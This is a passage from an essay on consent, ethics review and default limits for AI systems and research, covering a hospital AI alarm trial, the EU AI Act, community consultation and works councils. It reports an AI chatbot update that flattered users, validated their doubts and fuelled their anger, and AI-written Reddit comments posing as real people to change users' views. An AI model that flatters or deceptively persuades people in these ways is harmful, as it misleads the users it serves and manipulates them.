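The first reason is that the risk is minimal, because DeepCARS supplements standard care without altering how staff work. But the same protocol says DeepCARS replaces the usual scores. A patient whom the old score would have flagged but DeepCARS misses is worse off for being in the trial. The researchers also assume that DeepCARS will cut cardiac arrests among high-risk patients by 40%, from 6.7% to about 4%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that little changes. Software that can prevent arrests by changing what staff do might also cause some if it performs badly. Kim and colleagues themselves mention another company's tool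 that became much less accurate at a new hospital.

They have a better argument for low risk. DeepCARS had done well in earlier studies at several hospitals, while a systematic review found that the usual scores may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths. Doctors could also still use their own judgement. The risk was therefore probably small, but this argument would not hold for an untested product.

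An independent safety board also checked the number of cardiac arrests three times during the trial. A rise of more than 50% over the same months of earlier years would trigger a special review. That is a high threshold, since an increase from 4 to 5.9 arrests per 1,000 admissions would not reach it. Doctors at the hospitals' regular meetings on deaths and cardiac arrests could raise concerns sooner.

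The second reason given is that the waiver does not affect patients' rights or welfare, because they keep their access to standard care. This is at most an argument about welfare, since a patient who receives excellent care may still object to being a research subject without her knowledge. The protocol also cites the waiver as one reason for involving no patients or members of the public in planning the trial. But if researchers are not going to ask each patient for consent, they have more reason to ask some patients for their views beforehand.

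The third reason is that asking everyone is not feasible and could bias the sample. The claim about feasibility is doubtful. Expected enrolment is about 50 patients per hospital per day. At ten minutes per patient, asking them all would take a little over eight hours, or roughly one full-time employee every day of the year. This is expensive but possible, and SACHRP would not let a board waive consent solely to save money where that weakens the protection of patients' rights.

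The claim about bias is much stronger. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 ward patients, of whom 1,000 are at high risk. Staff get consent from 80% of the others but from only 40% of the high-risk patients, many of whom are confused or exhausted. The trial then has 7,200 low-risk patients and 400 high-risk ones. It is missing more than half of the patients researchers most need to study, and the high-risk patients who remain are probably the healthier ones.

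Hospitals would also find it hard to honour a refusal of the software itself, because they typically introduce such tools through one update of the whole record system (Kim, Schauer and Ciolino, 2025, *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research*). Staff who had to use different warning scores for neighbouring beds could also easily mix them up.

These are good reasons not to require individual consent for the trial, but they don't justify leaving patients uninformed. A leaflet at admission could explain the trial and let people keep their records out of the analysis. If 3% did so, the researchers would lose about 2,200 of 72,695 patients, which would hardly affect the results unless those patients were very unusual.

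### Which tools should patients hear about?

If the four hospitals had simply bought DeepCARS and switched it on, using it would have been ordinary care, and no research board would have had to consider consent. *An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices* (Rose and Shapiro, 2024) would let hospitals use some of these tools without telling patients and would require notice or formal consent for the rest.

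The outcome depends on five considerations. Hospitals ask how independently the tool makes decisions, how far it departs from standard practice, whether patients deal with it directly, how much clinical risk it adds, and how much work it would take to notify patients or get their consent. According to Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI* (2024), the framework turns these into a score. Here is how it might sort four kinds of tool:

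| Tool | What matters most | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Software that moves urgent X-rays to the top of the pile | A radiologist still reads every image | No notice |
| A ward alarm such as DeepCARS | Staff decide, but it replaces the usual score | Notice |
| A chatbot that questions patients about depression | Patients deal with it directly | Notice, or consent if it affects their treatment |
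| A system that diagnoses eye disease with no doctor checking | It decides alone, and a mistake could cost someone their sight | Consent |

The first category is reasonable, because patients who had to hear about every program in the hospital would soon stop listening. Stanford Law School's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) notes that doctors seldom tell patients about software that automatically interprets electrocardiograms, even though it affects treatment.

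The fifth consideration, the difficulty of asking, is harder to justify. It may be a good reason to put up a poster instead of sending 50,000 letters, but it has no bearing on whether a patient has a claim against being diagnosed by an unsupervised machine. A hospital could also use it to give a lower rating to the very tools it uses on the most people.

In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue that if a doctor has good reason to think a tool is faulty, telling patients about it or getting their consent doesn't make using it acceptable. They add that patients and doctors usually can't opt out of some tools, such as automatic sepsis warnings built into the record system. For these, the hospital has a duty to establish that the tool is safe, effective and fair. Patients can't check that themselves, which is a strong argument for having a committee review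 AI tools before a hospital buys them, even when no research is involved.

### Two experiments that caused an outcry

American research rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. A warehouse that tries two scoring systems on its packers to see which makes them faster is improving its operations, and usually doesn't need an ethics committee to review the trial. If a professor with federal funding joins in and plans to publish the results, the trial generally does need review, even though the packers' experience is the same.

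Facebook's study of emotions shows how easily a project can go ahead with neither individual consent nor ethics review. For a week in January 2012, the company reduced the number of positive or negative posts that some users saw. *All the world's a laboratory*, an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, puts the number of users at 689,003. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, people who saw fewer negative posts then used very slightly more positive words and very slightly fewer negative ones.

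When the study appeared in 2014, critics objected that users had consented only by accepting Facebook's terms of service, and that no outside body had properly reviewed the study. Two of the three researchers had ties to Cornell University, but Cornell's reviewers decided that Facebook's experiment fell outside their programme. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules. Verma (2014), the editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

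The psychologist Tal Yarkoni replied that talk of manipulation was overblown because online platforms constantly nudge their users in this way without asking. He was right about the platforms, but this counts against their everyday practice rather than in favor of the experiment.

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit went before an ethics committee. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly posted AI-written comments, 1,783 of them according to The Decoder, in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Some of the AI accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-generated comments.

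The researchers told The Post (2025) that asking for consent beforehand had been impractical. In a sense it was, because people who know they are arguing with a machine may react differently. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told the newspaper that high social value can justify deception in research. But these users had come to talk to other people, often about things that mattered to them. The researchers also falsely told the AI model that the users had given informed consent, so it should not worry about ethics or privacy, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

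The university later said that its committee had called the study exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Review by a committee that cannot block a project makes the project look approved without protecting its participants. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by the approval and gave the lead researcher a warning. The team decided not to publish.

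The story broke on 26 April 2025, a day after OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI later said the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because other tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days.

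No ethics committee had to approve that update, though it reached vastly more people than the Reddit experiment. OpenAI did not intend the effect, and its users at least knew that they were talking to an AI. Even so, the two received different scrutiny because one was academic research and the other was a product. Trivial product changes, such as a new button colour, don't need ethics review. A sensible rule would require it when a company deliberately tests ways of changing people's moods, beliefs or health, or releases a change likely to have such effects on a large scale.

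### Consent to be tested on

The AI Act partly closes this gap in Europe. Article 60 allows companies to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, including systems that evaluate workers or help decide who receives welfare benefits. The company must submit a plan to the national regulator. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. Tests can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

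Under Article 61, the company must get people's free and informed consent before testing the system on them. It must also tell them how to request the reversal of any decision the system makes about them. They can leave the test at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted.

Article 61 is stricter than the American waiver because it has no general exception for cases where asking for consent is impracticable. But it applies only to testing before launch. If a warehouse software company wanted to test a new scoring system on the packer, it would need his free consent, which he is hardly in a position to give. Once the system is on sale, the warehouse can use it on him without that consent. A company that wants to avoid the testing rule therefore has a reason to launch the system early and learn from its use on customers' workers.

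The Act makes one exception, for law enforcement. If asking for consent would prevent the test, police can go ahead without it, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the subjects, and that the police delete the subjects' data afterwards. For example, a police force testing software that estimates whether suspects will reoffend could run it in the background and compare its predictions with what happens later, without showing the scores to the officers handling the cases.

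The condition is hard to enforce because a suspect who doesn't know about the test cannot complain if an officer sees her score and treats her more harshly. The public also cannot see the part of the EU's database that lists police tests. Only the regulator can find out whether the police kept to the condition, so suspects' protection depends on the regulator's inspections.

### Treating a launch as an experiment

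The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that society cannot learn everything about a new technology before using it, so its introduction is always a kind of experiment. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he proposes 16 conditions for running such experiments responsibly. Some limit harm. There must be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, and those in charge must contain those risks, expand gradually, monitor what happens, and be willing to stop. Others concern fairness, such as extra protection for vulnerable people and compensation for irreversible harm.

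Van de Poel asks that the subjects of an experiment be informed, that they be able to influence it and withdraw from it, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. He does not require individual consent, which would let one person block a technology that affects a whole city. These conditions would favour testing AI glasses in one town, with an agreed date for deciding whether to continue, over selling them worldwide. The main problem would remain, because a passer-by could withdraw only by staying off the street.

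The framework's questions are better than those most ethics committees ask, because they cover harm to people who are not research subjects. American boards, by contrast, are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results as research risks. The framework's weakness is that it is voluntary. Van de Poel also gives no formula for weighing its 16 conditions against one another, so a company could satisfy the easy ones and claim to have done well overall.

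Under Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began with a large AI grant programme, researchers cannot receive their funding until they describe the risks their project poses to society and commit to reducing them. A panel of academics from several fields discusses their statement with them and may ask for changes. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the first year the panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, misuse, and unrepresentative data.

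All the researchers who answered the evaluation were willing to use the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. These results are encouraging, but there were only a few dozen respondents, the people who created the review were evaluating it, and nobody measured whether the projects did less harm. The approach works because the university controls the grant and can make researchers wait for it, whereas a company paying for its own product has no such funder.

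Companies have therefore set up their own boards. After the outcry in 2014, Facebook introduced an internal review process for its research. Internal reviewers understand the product and can see a project early, when it is still easy to change, but they work for the company they are judging. Outside members are more independent, though a company can ignore them too. In 2019 Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, accepted its AI ethics board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. Three years later, a majority of the board opposed even a small trial of Taser-armed drones for police. Within weeks, Axon announced plans to put such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

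The board had some influence because its members could resign publicly, but it had no power to stop the project. A company that wants its board to partly substitute for consent should let the board block a launch and publish its objections, and should give members fixed terms that managers cannot cut short.

### Capture, delay and inconsistent rulings

Critics of ethics review say that committees come to serve the people they are supposed to check. The FDA answers that members with a conflict of interest may not take part in a decision, except to provide information. This rule covers a member who owns shares in the sponsor, but not a university board whose members all work for the institution that wants the grant, or a commercial board that needs repeat customers.

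In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, sent ethics boards a made-up study of a surgical gel. Two boards rejected it, one of them calling it junk, but a third, a commercial board, approved it. Capture, or at least carelessness, is therefore a real danger, and regulators can detect it by sending more fake studies. Researchers can reduce the danger by keeping a company away from the results. In VITAL-MD, several researchers work for VUNO and the company's servers hold the data, but its staff cannot read the outcomes until the database is final, and outside statisticians carry out the analysis.

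Critics object that review can take months while AI companies update their products every few weeks, so people who would benefit from a good tool have to wait. VITAL-MD needed approval from four boards, which gave their decisions over more than three months, from December 2024 to March 2025. All four reached the same conclusion, so one board acting for all the hospitals would probably have been enough. Companies could also get approval for a type of update in advance and return to the committee only for changes that go beyond it. Any review will still cause some delay, but the agreeable version of ChatGPT might never have reached the public if someone with the power to stop it had spent another week on the testers' doubts.

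Inconsistency is the best documented of the three complaints. SACHRP wrote that boards vary in how they apply the waiver criteria, especially in studies with several sites, and that they wrongly grant some waivers and wrongly refuse others. The FDA lets boards write their own procedures and promises more guidance. Some variation is harmless, because a study that would upset people in one town may not bother those in another. Variation is harder to defend when two boards review the same protocol for the same kind of patient and differ only because one takes "practicably" to mean "conveniently".

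Courts face the same problem and handle it by publishing their reasons, so that later judges can follow an earlier ruling or explain why they disagree. Ethics boards usually keep their reasons private. If they published each waiver with the grounds for it, other boards could compare their own decisions, and a former patient of one of the four Korean hospitals could find out why nobody had asked for her consent.

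## Agreement by a community or its representatives

An ethics board decides for people who did not choose its members and have usually never heard of it. A group that includes the affected people, or a body they elect, has a better claim to speak for them. Its authority to give permission for them is less clear, because the affected people disagree with one another and nobody has asked most of them.

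### What a group can give away

A group can waive claims that its members hold jointly or have handed over to it. Suppose the tenants of an apartment block vote 30 to 10 to put a camera in the shared hallway. They need some way of deciding about the hallway, and a vote is a fair one. But the same vote couldn't authorise a camera in one tenant's bedroom, because the bedroom isn't the group's to decide about. The hard cases involve both joint and individual claims. For example, a hallway camera that recognises faces monitors a shared space, but it also measures the faces of the ten tenants who voted no.

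John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people who agree to form a community also agree to accept the decisions of its majority. His argument fits a union, which workers choose to join and can leave, but not a city's future accident victims, who never joined a group.

Groups take part in decisions about AI and research in several ways, which leave dissenters in different positions:

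| Arrangement | What the group can do | Where a dissenter stands |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Tell the organisers what it thinks | The organisers may go ahead anyway |
| Bargaining through representatives | Refuse, or agree on terms | The agreement usually binds her, but she can vote for other representatives |
| Legislation | Permit or forbid the practice for everyone | The law binds her, but she can vote, campaign or challenge it in court |

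### Consulting a city before an emergency trial

The American exception to informed consent for emergency research requires community consultation, which means discussing the study beforehand with the population it will draw on. In its 2013 guidance, the FDA says that researchers must consult both the community where the study takes place, including ambulance crews and hospital staff, and the people most likely to end up in the study. For a trial on serious injuries, the FDA suggests consulting teenage boys, who have more car accidents, and their parents. A hospital that wanted to test its scan-reading tool on crash victims at night should therefore visit high schools as well as the city council.

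Researchers have also consulted communities in less formal settings. *Community consultation for Exception from Informed Consent (EFIC)* describes a cardiac arrest trial whose organisers surveyed people at basketball games and in emergency department waiting rooms, and advertised on the radio and in newspapers.

Public disclosure is a separate duty to publish the plans and later the results, and it is one-way communication. The FDA does not accept a legal notice or a letter to specialists as sufficient.

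The review board must consider objections but is not bound by them. It can demand changes, exclude an objecting group (such as a religious sect, if staff can recognise its members) or refuse to allow the study in that community. If it approves a study that part of the community opposes, its minutes should record the opposition and the board's reasons. Under the guidance, boards should not treat an empty meeting as a sign that nobody objects.

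The FDA says that consulting a community is not the same as getting its consent, and that a community cannot consent on behalf of its members. In Relias Media's *An EICER guide for IRBs*, however, one researcher recommends telephone surveys as a balanced way of "asking the community to consent to the research". Michael Sayre, an emergency physician, recalls that experts at a 2007 conference could not agree on what role consultation should play in a review board's final decision. The FDA is right, because even if 80% of a city supports a trial, the other 20% have not given anyone permission.

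When the FDA was drafting the exception, the Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans, argued that skipping consent is fair only where few people would refuse (FDA, *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent*, 1996). Suppose two hospitals in different towns each enrol 200 unconscious patients. If 10% of people in the first town would refuse and 40% in the second, the trial enrols 20 people against their wishes in the first and 80 in the second. Distrust of research is often highest in poor and minority communities, so they would suffer most of these violations. The Service wanted researchers to consider going elsewhere if such communities did not agree.

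The FDA largely accepted this. It replied that it would never write a rule allowing researchers to skip consent where people would refuse if asked. Taken literally, that would forbid every trial under the exception, since some patients in any city would refuse. The FDA must have meant communities where refusal is common, but it didn't say how many likely refusals would rule out a trial.

### What people say when asked

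ProTECT III, a trial of the hormone progesterone for brain injuries, ran at 49 American trauma centres. Afterwards, researchers interviewed 85 of the patients or their surrogates. According to Trauma System News' *What do patients think about being enrolled in trauma research* (2015), 72% accepted the trial's use of the exception in general, and 78% accepted their own inclusion. Mahon and colleagues give the 72% as support in the consultation before the trial, but this seems to be a mistake, since both figures come from the later interviews.

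The consultation itself was much larger, with 2,612 survey participants at 12 sites, according to *Does experience matter?* by Scicluna, Ali and colleagues. Mahon and colleagues list the main report on it, *Consulting communities when patients cannot consent* by Dickert, Mah and colleagues, among the studies in which roughly 50–60% accepted research without consent. Approval therefore seems to have been higher among the people in the trial than among those consulted about it. This difference is not reassuring about the consultation, because patients who have come through a trial are judging something that has already happened to them.

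In the ProTECT III interviews, 55% of Black respondents accepted their own inclusion, compared with 83% of white respondents. There were only 11 Black respondents, so 55% means six people, and one more yes would have raised it to 64%. Mahon and colleagues found about as many studies that showed a link between ethnicity and acceptance as studies that showed none. In an epilepsy trial, 36% of Black participants disagreed with enrolment without prior consent, compared with 23% of white participants. Some of the inconsistency probably comes from crude categories such as "non-white".

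Results also depend on whom researchers ask. *Community consultation in emergency research*, by McCullough, Mangus and colleagues, describes a consultation about a brain-injury study at a public hospital. The researchers telephoned 456 random county residents, interviewed 566 people at the hospital, and consulted a third group chosen in another way. According to the review *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, 58% of the 1,136 people consulted thought that skipping consent was justified, but Mahon and colleagues report that only about 23% of Hispanic respondents did. A board that saw only the overall figure would miss how little support there was among Hispanic respondents.

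### Bracelets and registers

A person who objects to a trial can sometimes opt out beforehand by wearing a bracelet, carrying a card like Georgette Malette's, or having a note added to her driving licence. The FDA encourages such arrangements but does not require them, and lets each board decide whether they are feasible.

One site of a large cardiac arrest trial offered "NO STUDY" bracelets from 2007 to 2009 and mentioned them in all its publicity. Fifty people asked for one. Nelson, Deiorio and colleagues surveyed 46 of them for *Why persons choose to opt out of an exception from informed consent* (2013). Although 70% agreed that emergency research is important, 87% objected to any research without consent, not only to this trial, so no improvement to the trial could have met their objection. Some worried that the study would interfere with their end-of-life wishes, and others mentioned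 past unethical research. Some had misunderstood the protocol, and better information might have changed their minds.

In a trial that gave plasma to badly injured patients in helicopters, the organisers consulted the community and offered opt-out bracelets by email or phone. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, later held 93 interviews with patients and surrogates from the Pittsburgh site. None of the interviewees recalled hearing about the trial through the consultation, and none had known about the bracelets. Eight interviewees (8.6%) said they would have opted out.

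Memory may explain part of this, since the interviews took place a median of 3.5 years after enrolment and nearly half the respondents did not remember being enrolled. But the main reason is that consultation reaches so few of the people who later enter a trial. Suppose researchers speak to 5,000 people in a region of one million, and 169 people from the region later enter the trial, as many as in Pittsburgh. On average, fewer than one of the 169 will have been consulted. A board can use consultation on this scale to learn what people think, but not to give most future patients a chance to refuse.

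Not wearing an opt-out bracelet therefore doesn't show that a person agrees. If 8.6% of a city of 500,000 would rather opt out, 43,000 people need a bracelet, and a trial that hands out 50 reaches almost none of them.

Some researchers conclude that opt-outs are pointless. Their argument is a good one against registers but weaker against bracelets. In *Unpacking the 'black box of horrendousness'*, a British trial manager describes setting up a register for a cardiac arrest trial because an ethics committee had asked for it. Nobody signed up, and the manager adds that if people had, paramedics would have had to stop and check names while a patient was dying. A paramedic can see a bracelet without looking anything up, and if only 50 people in a city care enough to wear one, leaving them out has little effect on the trial.

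### Can software listen to a community?

Consultations can produce more text than a board has time to read. *Analyzing patient perspectives with large language models* (Kornblith, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could help, using 102 interviews from nine sites. The interviews were held before a trial of a simpler way for paramedics to choose drug doses for children having seizures. GPT-4 rated 3,692 answers from very negative to very positive and sorted some of them into themes, such as worries about consent.

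Three human reviewers rated 123 of the same answers. GPT-4 agreed with their average rating less closely (a kappa of 0.69) than the reviewers agreed with one another (0.78 to 0.92). In 4.7% of cases, GPT-4 and a reviewer gave opposite ratings, one positive and one negative. When sorting answers by theme, reviewers chose the same category as GPT-4 in 86.8% of cases and the same category as one another in 86.7%.

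These are respectable scores for a model from 2023, and newer models may do better. The bigger problem is that the ratings measure mood, and average mood is a poor guide to how many people support a study. For example, when interviewers asked whether people had any more questions, a common reply was "nothing else", which can count as negative although it expresses no objection. GPT-4 rated about 51% of all answers positive, but Mahon and colleagues report that 70% of people in the same trial's consultation supported enrolling children without prior consent.

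The reviewers were all investigators, so the test shows that GPT-4's interpretations of answers are similar to researchers', but not that either match what the speakers meant. Kornblith and colleagues also had no demographic data on individual speakers, so they could not check whether the model misread some groups more than others.

PECARN's *Can AI Help Us Better Understand Community Perspectives in Clinical Trials?*, a summary by a paediatric emergency research network, says that such models can help researchers "listen at scale". Listening requires the power to change the plan as well as accurate reading. If a mother says that her son reacts badly to the drug, somebody with power over the protocol has to hear about it, even if the other 101 people are enthusiastic. A chart of average ratings would hide her answer, but the same model could pull out every objection and show the board the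 original words. The FDA already advises boards to consider hearing discussions directly rather than relying on an investigator's summary, and boards have no more reason to rely on an investigator's software. A board of ten could divide 102 half-hour interviews, about 51 hours in total, and hear them all within a week.

### Works councils

Consultation leaves the power to decide with the organisers. German employees can share that power through a works council, which all staff at a workplace elect, whether or not they belong to a union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers an AI monitor that scores packers.

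If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The chair can side with the employer, so the council's refusal is not final, but the employer cannot override it alone. Since 2021, the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert to assess AI, and the employer pays for one. This helps meet the conditions of information and freedom, because an expert can examine the scoring system in ways no packer could.

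Together, the packers have a power to refuse that none of them has alone. Suppose a warehouse with 200 packers gains €300 a year per packer from the monitor, or €60,000 in total, and replacing a packer costs €2,000. The manager can replace one packer who refuses and keep the scheme, but replacing all 200 would cost €400,000, more than the warehouse gains from the monitor in six years. It is also harder for the manager to punish those who lead the refusal, because the packers elect the council by secret ballot and it speaks for all of them.

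A council can also agree to a system on conditions, which makes negotiation more flexible than a legal ban. It might accept scores for whole teams but not for individuals, or forbid managers to use scores in dismissals. It could also allow warnings for the call-centre worker who would welcome one about her temper, though it cannot permit what the AI Act forbids.

Most German workplaces have no works council to exercise this right, because staff must elect one and many never do. The right also depends on whether the employer can monitor employees. In 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there.

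A works agreement binds every employee it covers, including a packer who dislikes it. But he keeps his rights under data protection law. In a 2024 case about personnel software, the EU's Court of Justice held that works agreements on employees' data must meet the GDPR's general requirements, and that courts must be able to review fully whether they do. The council can therefore negotiate how the employer uses the packer's data, but cannot agree to less protection than the GDPR requires.

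### A strike over digital replicas

SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents American video game performers, went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI copies of performers' voices and movements. The strike lasted almost eleven months, and in July 2025 about 95% of those voting approved a new contract. The contract requires companies to tell performers how they intend to use a digital replica and to get their consent. Performers can suspend that consent for new material during a strike. The contract also raised pay immediately by about 15%.

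The agreement leaves consent to each actor and strengthens her position in negotiating it. An actor who negotiates alone may have to accept whatever a studio writes into the contract, like the translator whom the agency offered half the usual rate. The union's terms require every studio that has signed to ask for consent, so she does not lose work to an actor who gave up the right to be asked. The right to suspend consent also protects the union's bargaining power, because a studio could otherwise use the actors' replicas to keep working without them. She may still feel pressure to consent when a part depends on it, and studios that have not signed the agreement have no obligations to her under it.

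### Passers-by have only a parliament

The 200 people on a shopping street cannot elect a council, because they do not know one another and most of them are gone within five minutes. Residents could vote on AI glasses, but commuters and visitors may outnumber them. Groups such as HateAid campaign, often well, for people who are filmed secretly, but passers-by did not choose these groups and cannot remove them. A maker of smart glasses that negotiated with such a group would get useful advice, but it would not have permission from anyone on the street.

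Most passers-by have some part in electing a legislature, though children and tourists have none. Unlike a consultation, a legislature can bind both the wearer of a device and its manufacturer. In 2020, for example, the city council of Portland, Oregon, barred private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants, so customers no longer had to find out which shops used it.

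Legislatures can also authorise uses of AI that individuals have not consented to. The EU's AI Act generally prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, but lets each country pass a law permitting it for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use. A woman walking past the camera still has not consented, but people she could vote for have publicly debated its use and set limits that a court can enforce.

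Whether agreement by representatives is enough depends on the claim at stake. When it is unclear where a claim begins, as with a pedestrian's claim against AI glasses, somebody has to decide, and an elected legislature has more right to do so than a company. But a parliament that took away a person's claim not to be experimented on while unconscious would wrong that person, even if the vote was legal. Legislatures are also slow and have many other issues to deal with. General elections are a poor way to express a view about AI glasses, since few people choose a party for its policy on them.

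### Loud voices and outvoted people

One objection to all these arrangements is that representatives are unlike the people they represent. When the FDA proposed the emergency exception, it received about 90 comments in 45 days. Many supporters were organisations, such as the American Medical Association and the National Stroke Association, while the 16 opponents were mostly individuals. The people most likely to be in future trials, such as young men who drive too fast, probably did not comment.

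Random sampling can correct for unrepresentative attendance at meetings when organisers want to know how many people agree. For finding problems, variety among the participants matters more than correct proportions. A member of a religious minority who explains why a treatment is forbidden to her has told the board something important, even if she is the only such person in the room. Organisers should therefore sample at random and also seek out a variety of people, and should not report turnout at a meeting as a measure of how many people agree.

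The harder objection is that a majority has no right to give away what belongs to a minority. Suppose 150 fast packers vote for a monitor because it comes with a bonus, while 50 slower ones will lose money and perhaps their jobs. The vote was fair and the council represented everyone, but the 50 have not agreed to give anything up. A defender of the council can reply that the warehouse will have a single policy on monitoring, and it is better for the packers to choose it together than for the manager to choose it alone. This is a good reply when the same decision has to apply to everyone, and the council can strengthen it by insisting that nobody loses pay or is dismissed because of a score.

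The reply fails where people can be treated differently from one another. Neighbouring beds on a ward can hardly use different alarm systems, but an ambulance crew can leave one patient out of a trial and give her the usual treatment. If she is wearing an opt-out bracelet, even overwhelming support for the trial gives the researchers no reason to ignore it.

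## Default limits on model behaviour and data use

A default restriction limits what an AI system does, or how a company uses data, without the affected person having to ask. For example, if AI glasses delete every image as soon as they have described it to the wearer, they protect pedestrians who have never heard of AI glasses. An opt-out bracelet, by contrast, helps only people who hear about a trial beforehand and care enough to wear one.

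Unlike a ban, a default is a limit that somebody is allowed to lift. The EU's ban on using AI to read workers' emotions applies even if a worker signs a consent form, but once a patient agrees, a doctor can turn on an AI note-taker that is off by default. Whoever sets a default therefore has to decide both the initial setting and who may change it.

### Starting from the refusal

When people can refuse, a company can start with whatever it wants to do, because refusals will correct it. The case for default restrictions is that nothing provides this correction when people can't refuse, so the system should protect by default what a refusal would have protected, and anyone who wants to loosen those limits should have to justify it.

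Suppose again that a man with AI glasses passes 200 people, ten of whom would refuse to appear in stored footage. If the glasses keep everything unless someone objects, they keep all ten, who don't know that there is anything to object to. If the glasses keep nothing, the ten are safe, and the other 190 lose whatever they would have gained from being in the footage. Call the harm to each of the ten *h* and the loss to each of the 190 *b*. The restriction is better for the passers-by as a group if

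10*h* > 190*b*, or *h* > 19*b*

A pedestrian gains almost nothing from being filmed by a stranger's glasses, so *b* is close to zero and even a slight harm favours the restriction. For unconscious patients whose scans need reading, *b* may be survival, and nearly all of them would accept the tool. The same reasoning therefore supports having the glasses discard footage of passers-by and letting the hospital use the tool to read the scans.

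The sum leaves out the wearer, who may badly want the footage. His wish is a reason to consider loosening the default, but he can't waive other people's claims, so he needs an argument that doesn't depend on their permission. The sum also counts a violation as a harm that enough small benefits could outweigh. Someone who thinks the ten people have a right not to be in the footage will want a stricter test.

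There are practical reasons to put the burden on the company. It knows what happens to the image, can change that, and earns the money. An overly strict default is also easier to correct than an overly loose one. A company can loosen a default with a software update, but it can't easily remove a woman's face from a model it has already trained.

Defaults also protect people who would draw attention to themselves by asking for protection. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) discusses messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, which scramble messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Billions of people have this protection without requesting it, so a journalist or dissident who uses it looks like everybody else. An app used mainly by one political group would reveal its users' politics even if nobody could read their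 messages. A nurse whose manager can see how often she pauses a ward sensor has a similar problem, which a sensor that starts paused would solve.

### Information in its proper setting

"Start from the refusal" leaves open what a refusal would have covered. The pedestrian can hardly object to a blind man learning that someone is walking towards him. The most useful theory for drawing the line is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On her account, privacy means that information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. A patient who tells a nurse how much he drinks expects her to tell the surgeon, but if she tells his employer the same thing, she violates his privacy.

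Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by whom it is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it moves. Those terms might be confidentiality, sale, a legal duty or the person's consent. Because consent is only one possible term, the theory offers a way to judge a flow even when nobody could have asked for permission.

People on a shopping street see a woman's face for a moment, don't learn her name, and forget her. Glasses that tell a blind wearer "a woman is coming towards you" and keep nothing stay close to those norms. If the glasses send her face to a company, attach a name and store both for a year, they change who receives the information, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. The default should therefore allow the description and block the sending, naming and storage. These changes also show that people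 in public do have privacy to lose, contrary to a common argument.

The theory has two weaknesses. First, existing norms can be bad, as in a warehouse where managers have always read the packers' messages. Nissenbaum therefore presumes in favour of existing norms, but lets someone overturn that presumption by showing that a new flow of information better serves the people involved and the purposes of the setting. Second, a company can create a new norm by ignoring the old one. If a tenth of pedestrians wore recording glasses for five years, people might come to expect filming, and the theory would seem to permit it. To prevent this, the presumption should favour the norms that existed before the product arrived, and the company should have to argue for any change.

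### Limits on data

The most dependable limit is not to collect the data, since nobody can leak, sell or train on a recording that doesn't exist. A fall detector on a ward can use radar or a coarse depth image instead of video. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for controls that people can understand from everyday physics. Many laptop owners put tape over the lens because they don't trust the camera's indicator light. Other people unplug a smart speaker because they don't trust its mute button, even when the button does cut off the microphone. The paper's prototypes include a webcam cover, and one of its design principles is that a sensor should switch itself off when its owner stops using it.

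Do and colleagues limit their proposal to devices that people own themselves. But someone facing a pair of camera glasses can see a closed shutter as easily as the wearer can, and it protects her better than a recording light because it blocks the camera. She would still need to know which glasses have a shutter, and it gives her no protection once the wearer opens it.

A device that has to collect data can often process it without sending it anywhere. Knodel and colleagues recommend this for AI features in encrypted messaging. If a phone isn't powerful enough, they would let a server do the work, but only to answer that user's own request and only if no third party can see or use the content without breaking the encryption. They think AI features in such apps should generally be off by default, and they list the consent of everyone in a group chat among the things a provider must consider.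 Their standard is strict because encryption's guarantee covers anything someone could derive from a message, including whether it contains a particular word. Processing on the device is not enough by itself, however. The parts of Meta's NameTag feature were on customers' phones and would still have measured strangers' faces.

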